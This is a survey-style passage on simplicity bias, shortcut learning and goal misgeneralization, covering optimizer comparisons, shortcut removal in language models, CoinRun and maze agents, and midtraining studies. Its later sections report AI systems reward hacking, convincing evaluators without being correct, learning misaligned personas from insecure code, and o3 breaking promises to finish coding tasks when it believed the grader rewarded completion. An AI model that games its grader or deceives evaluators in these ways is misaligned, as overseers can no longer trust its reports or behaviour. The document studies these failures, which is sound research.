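Simplicity bias also varies with the optimizer, and a weaker bias is not always safer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer and faster optimizer used to train the large language model DeepSeek-V4. SGD changes the weights most in the directions where the gradient is largest. Muon rescales each update so that all its independent directions have the same size. In a simplified linear network, SGD learns features one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed.

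To test how the choice of optimizer affects shortcut learning, the researchers added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that indicated the correct label. They trained a small convolutional network on these images and tested it on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon, but Muon overtook SGD as the pixel was made brighter. With a faint pixel, the digit's shape is the stronger feature, so SGD learns the shape first and starts relying on the pixel only later. With a bright pixel, SGD learns mainly the pixel, while Muon learns the shape as well.

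This experiment shows that SGD's simplicity bias can be an advantage when the data contain spurious features, at least in a small network, although earlier work had suggested it was a disadvantage. It also supports the distinction between simplicity and availability, because the better optimizer changed with the pixel's brightness while the rule connecting the pixel to the answer stayed equally simple. The comparison is limited because it uses the best accuracy reached at any point in training, and stopping at that point in practice would require test images without the shortcut.

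### Shortcuts in pretrained language models

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining should reduce the number of bits needed to describe core features, because the model already contains much of the structure it needs. In the invented example, if pretraining shortened the robust model's description from 2,000 bits to 400, that model would overtake the spurious model after 1,000 examples instead of 9,000. Marty and colleagues did not test this suggestion, and pretraining could also shorten the descriptions of other features.

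An older study supports the idea but suggests that the effect may require more than a billion words of pretraining text. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on sentences whose labels fitted two rules equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether "the" comes before "a". They then tested the models on sentences where the rules disagreed. Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rule when it was the only one available, but used the superficial rule when both were. Only the public version preferred the grammatical rule with some regularity.

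Lovering and colleagues reported in 2021 that how much a fine-tuned model relies on a feature depends on how easy the feature is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends this finding to training on rewards instead of labels.

More pretraining does not weaken every shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, on two tasks. The first was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where a common shortcut is to answer yes if the sentences share many words. The HANS test exposes this shortcut with pairs such as "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge". The second was to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, where mentions of demographic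 groups are a spurious feature. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the researchers applied a method for removing shortcuts.

| Test | Removal method | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS (word overlap) | Reweighting with a shortcut-only model | 52.4 | 65.0 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| CivilComments (worst group) | Last-layer retraining | 59.0 | 71.8 | 55.7 | 72.1 |

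RoBERTa was much less dependent on word overlap but did slightly worse on the worst-performing group of comments. The pretraining text may associate certain groups with hostile language, in which case more pretraining on such text would not help. Last-layer retraining worked best for toxicity but did not help with sentence pairs. The more effective method for sentence pairs was to train a second model on the superficial patterns alone, so that the main model gained less from learning them again.

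Ravuru and Srivastava also checked whether the models used the patterns found in the data. A language model proposed superficial patterns and edited examples to remove each one while keeping the meaning. If the edit lowered the probability of the associated answer, the classifier was using the pattern. Of ten patterns in the sentence-pair data, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, although it was strongly associated with contradiction in the data. A correlation in the training data therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned a shortcut.

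If the shortcut is known, users can reduce its effect without retraining the model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each input with different values of the spurious feature, such as the gender of the person in a biography, and average the predictions. On two text benchmarks and six language models, this often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data. The method depends on the second model changing nothing else that matters.

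Even when a model already has the intended ability, fine-tuning can replace it with a shortcut. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, started with a small Qwen model that could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with about 88% accuracy. They fine-tuned it on reviews in which a fixed marker preceded every negative review and no positive one. Accuracy fell to about 51% on a test where the marker was equally common in positive and negative reviews. The training reviews still expressed opinions, but the marker predicted their labels perfectly and was very easy to detect.

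For more natural shortcuts, Sun and Troitskii propose a repair that requires no further training. They split the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into independent directions and discarded the smallest 80% to 95%. Across three models and four datasets, this narrowed the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that contradict it by 23% to 68%, and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The best case in the abstract is a fivefold reduction, but 68% is only about threefold. The researchers also chose how much to discard by measuring the gap, so finding the best setting still requires examples labelled for the shortcut.

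Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, found a shortcut in the largest direction instead. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They argue that the insecure code in the training data comes with a malicious persona, and the model learns both. An earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this, because the broader misalignment did not appear when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

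One method fine-tunes a model normally and finds the direction in which each weight matrix changed most. It then fine-tunes the original model again, removing that direction from every gradient. After ordinary fine-tuning, 59.1% of a 32-billion-parameter coding model's answers to general questions were misaligned, or 4.0% excluding incoherent answers. The new method reduced both figures to zero. The model still wrote insecure code, its training task, in 92.3% of cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

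The method was less effective against political bias. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 0.397 with the new method. The financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 for quality with the new method, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.69 for the original model.

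Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' repair removes the largest directions of the weight change, while Sun and Troitskii's removes the smallest. When Sun and Troitskii removed the largest directions instead, accuracy on toxic comments collapsed faster than the gap narrowed. The difference may come from the data and the type of fine-tuning. A persona that runs through the whole training set can dominate the weight change, while a mention of a demographic group appears in only some comments. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also used LoRA, which restricts each weight change to a few directions, whereas Sun and Troitskii started from unrestricted fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii suggest that LoRA puts the task and the shortcut into the same few directions, but they did not test this directly. A method that removes a shortcut from one model could therefore remove the intended skill from another.

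## How a wrong feature becomes a wrong goal

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives wrong answers. An agent takes a series of actions, such as the moves in a video game, so a shortcut can lead it to do something difficult well but in pursuit of the wrong goal. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make high-reward actions more likely. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal, even though the training reward was correct.

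"Goal" here describes behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to an agent when its actions amount to performing some task well, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally or wants anything. The agent must also be able to learn the intended task quickly in the new setting. Otherwise they count the failure as one of skill, as they did when one agent got stuck after they turned its view of its game upside down.

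### From equal rewards to a wrong goal

The argument from simplicity bias to unintended goals has four steps:

1. The intended goal and some other goal earn the same reward in training.
2. The reward therefore cannot determine which of them the agent learns.
3. Training favours the one that is easier to learn.
4. That one may be a proxy goal, meaning a goal that earned the same reward as the intended goal in training and comes apart from it later.

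*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of the second step. In the paper, a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviors are best for both under every condition available in training. If a training method might produce any agent that maximizes the reward for one goal in training, then in an ambiguous environment it might produce an agent that pursues the other goal outside training. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it shows only that such an outcome is possible. Real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others that score equally well, and the third step is a claim about which agents are more likely.

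An agent can learn a proxy goal even if that goal sometimes conflicts with the intended one during training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen when the conflicts are rare enough and training stops slightly short of the best possible reward. Suppose the reward for each level of a game lies between 0 and 1, and the goals conflict on 1% of levels. If the agent fails completely on those levels, its average reward falls by at most 0.01, so training that tolerates a shortfall of that size may never correct the failure.

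Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal because it depends on simpler features, or because the agent achieves it more often and so gets more practice. They draw a comparison with human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

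Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the reward is flawed and the agent scores highly by doing something its designers did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calls this goal misspecification, gives the example of AI systems that got better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not give more correct answers. In goal misgeneralization, the agent scores badly on the training reward once the setting changes. Rohin Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned to follow a partner that visited them in that order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following, although it lost reward and could observe the losses.

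A better reward can fix reward hacking but not goal misgeneralization, where the reward was already right. In practice, it may be hard to tell which has occurred. InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training covered mostly innocuous questions, it may have learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded the harmful answer too.

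### Running past the coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it and competently continued to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and increasing that percentage reduced it further.

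Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated this with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. An agent trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it was mostly hitting coins by accident. When they instead varied the coin's position evenly over the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere, including places where it had never encountered one. Simplicity bias may well have helped, because once the coin moves around, no single destination reliably earns the full reward, and "go to the coin" is probably the simplest rule that does.

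Other proxies are harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues started with a maze where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they varied its position within larger and larger regions around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three similar environments. In two of them, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. In the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually lay in the same place as the cheese, about 1% was enough.

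What the CoinRun agent had learned is also less clear than it looks. Its network had two outputs, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest by the end wall, where the coin had been in training, and hardly changed when the coin was missing. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, away from where the estimate was highest. "Move right" describes the agent's actions well, but the reward estimate had learned a different proxy from the same training reward.

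A proxy doesn't need to be visually simple either. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could earn a reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to collect keys because this goal is less sparse than opening chests. This explanation depends on how often the agent gets practice, so it would hold even if keys and chests were equally easy to recognize.

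### Colour, shape and the random seed

The experiment that seems closest to simplicity bias tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The obvious explanation is that colour is simpler than shape, because a network can detect it from single pixels but has to combine many pixels to recognize a shape.

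Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training more than 1,000 agents in a smaller maze. Within each experiment they changed only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a network can detect a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel cannot detect a red line, so it can detect only the yellow gem.

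Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red line and a green line on a black background. The agents split about evenly between the two, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel, which changed with the random seed.

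They also found that the original experiment had made the gem easier to see than the line. Shrinking the image to the agent's resolution erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. This difference can't fully explain the preference for the gem, because the first agent they trained after removing the difference still preferred the gem.

These results limit the simplicity explanation but do not refute it. Simplicity may explain why an agent relies on a channel instead of a shape, but the red and green channels are about equally simple, so simplicity cannot predict which one the agent will use. Harshay Shah and colleagues also found that networks learned different features from different random starts when all the features were equally simple. 44% of the variation remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow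 gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Testing one agent may therefore reveal little about an agent trained the same way with another seed.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a more consistent pattern. They trained 108 agents to reach either one object or two different objects in sequence, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that were not in their training. For each agent, they used the results from three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often. Training had not required this consistency, because the agents had never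 had to choose between objects.

Shape usually influenced the choices of Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, the reverse of the earlier result. Image resolution may partly explain this. Their agents saw mazes of 8 by 8 squares in images 128 pixels wide. The agents of Langosco and colleagues saw mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares in images 64 pixels wide, where a square could be less than three pixels across. This explanation is a guess, because the objects and the training also differed, but it fits the finding that a feature's availability depends on how it appears in the input.

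An agent's preferences also depended on what it had learned first. Agents were still attracted to features of the first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features, an effect that Brown and Young liken to gradient starvation. Reversing the order of the goals could change an agent's final preferences considerably, so which goal is easier to learn depends partly on the agent's earlier training.

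### Can varied training separate the goals?

Each step of the argument is plausible on its own, but how often the steps lead to a wrong goal is unknown. Rohin Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. The intended goal may also be the easier one to learn, in which case simplicity bias makes the network more likely to learn it.

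Even when the proxy is easier, training on situations that separate the two goals can prevent the failure, but it can be hard to foresee which situations are needed. In a simple grid game from the same study, an agent earned reward for apples, lost it when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of that time. In otherwise identical games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on games of 100 steps solved the problem, but the designers first had to realize that length mattered.

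Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer a partial way round this. They train the agent more on levels with high regret, where its reward falls furthest below the best achievable. An agent with a proxy goal has high regret on exactly the levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, so the method can find those levels without anyone identifying the proxy. In the maze where the cheese usually lay in one corner, every version of the method worked when 1% of levels separated the two goals, whereas standard training needed about 10%.

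However, the method requires knowing the best achievable reward. In an environment with keys and chests, one version estimated it from the agent's best attempts and did worse than standard training, because the agent rarely did well on those levels by chance. A version that calculated the true maximum worked in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. The approach also assumes that designers can generate levels that separate the goals and that the reward is correct in them. Both assumptions are easy to meet for a maze, but neither is safe for an assistant that handles someone's email.

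### Language-model agents

Language models can show similar behaviour without any training on the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, to reach a goal square in a text maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

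This behavior closely resembles that of the agent that hoarded keys, but it may have a different cause. The researchers prompted the model rather than training it on mazes, so it had no history of being rewarded equally for keys and goal squares. It may have pursued the key because keys usually matter in the text it learned from, or because the prompt explained what the key was. Calling this goal misgeneralization is therefore an inference.

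Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, come closer to a direct test. They trained language models on invented documents about dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes, either to maximize profit or according to a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a large model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. Since both motives fit the fine-tuning examples, the difference came from the earlier documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report the same kind of effect in *Model Spec Midtraining*. In their toy example, two models received identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences, but one came to favour affordable things and the other American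 things, depending on the documents they had trained on earlier.

A few conflicting examples can undo this. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. As in CoinRun, a small share of the data contained all the information about which goal to learn. Training should produce this shift, since only one motive now fitted every example. But the shift would be a problem if the 2% were mistakes, and talking to the first model would not have revealed it, because that model endorsed the charter about as readily after the change as before.

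The charter motive gave way more easily than the profit motive. Simplicity bias would predict this, since maximizing profit meant picking the cheapest option, while the charter had seven clauses. But Baines and colleagues did not measure how easy either motive was to learn, and profit may just be more familiar from pretraining. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* similarly argues that a model may most easily learn values already prominent in what it knows, though this is a conjecture with no experimental support.

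Early lessons also may not last long in realistic training. In a smaller model trained with reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, and without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points after supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after a model was trained for reasoning. The persistence that Brown and Young found in mazes therefore may not carry over to language models.

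One proxy goal, getting high scores from the grader, could survive even very varied training. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Wherever it scores correctly, a model with this goal behaves just like one that does what the developers want, so new tasks don't separate the two goals if the grader scores those tasks reliably too. Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about honesty: even if an evaluator makes no mistakes in training, a model may learn to predict the evaluator's verdicts instead of reporting its own beliefs, and the difference appears only where the evaluator is wrong.

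Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this proxy in saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two versions of each copy on invented documents. In the first version's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the second's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. For a copy from late in training, the first version broke an explicit promise in order to finish a coding task 87% of the time, and the second did so 9% of the time. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

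This is good evidence that the model had become more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. It is weaker evidence of goal misgeneralization, which requires a correct training reward. Models can often pass coding tests by cheating, and the run may have rewarded some of that. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen the tendency because tracking what the grader rewards scores well across many environments. Tracking the grader would then be one short rule that replaces many, but their experiments do not measure whether it is easier to learn than the intended goal.
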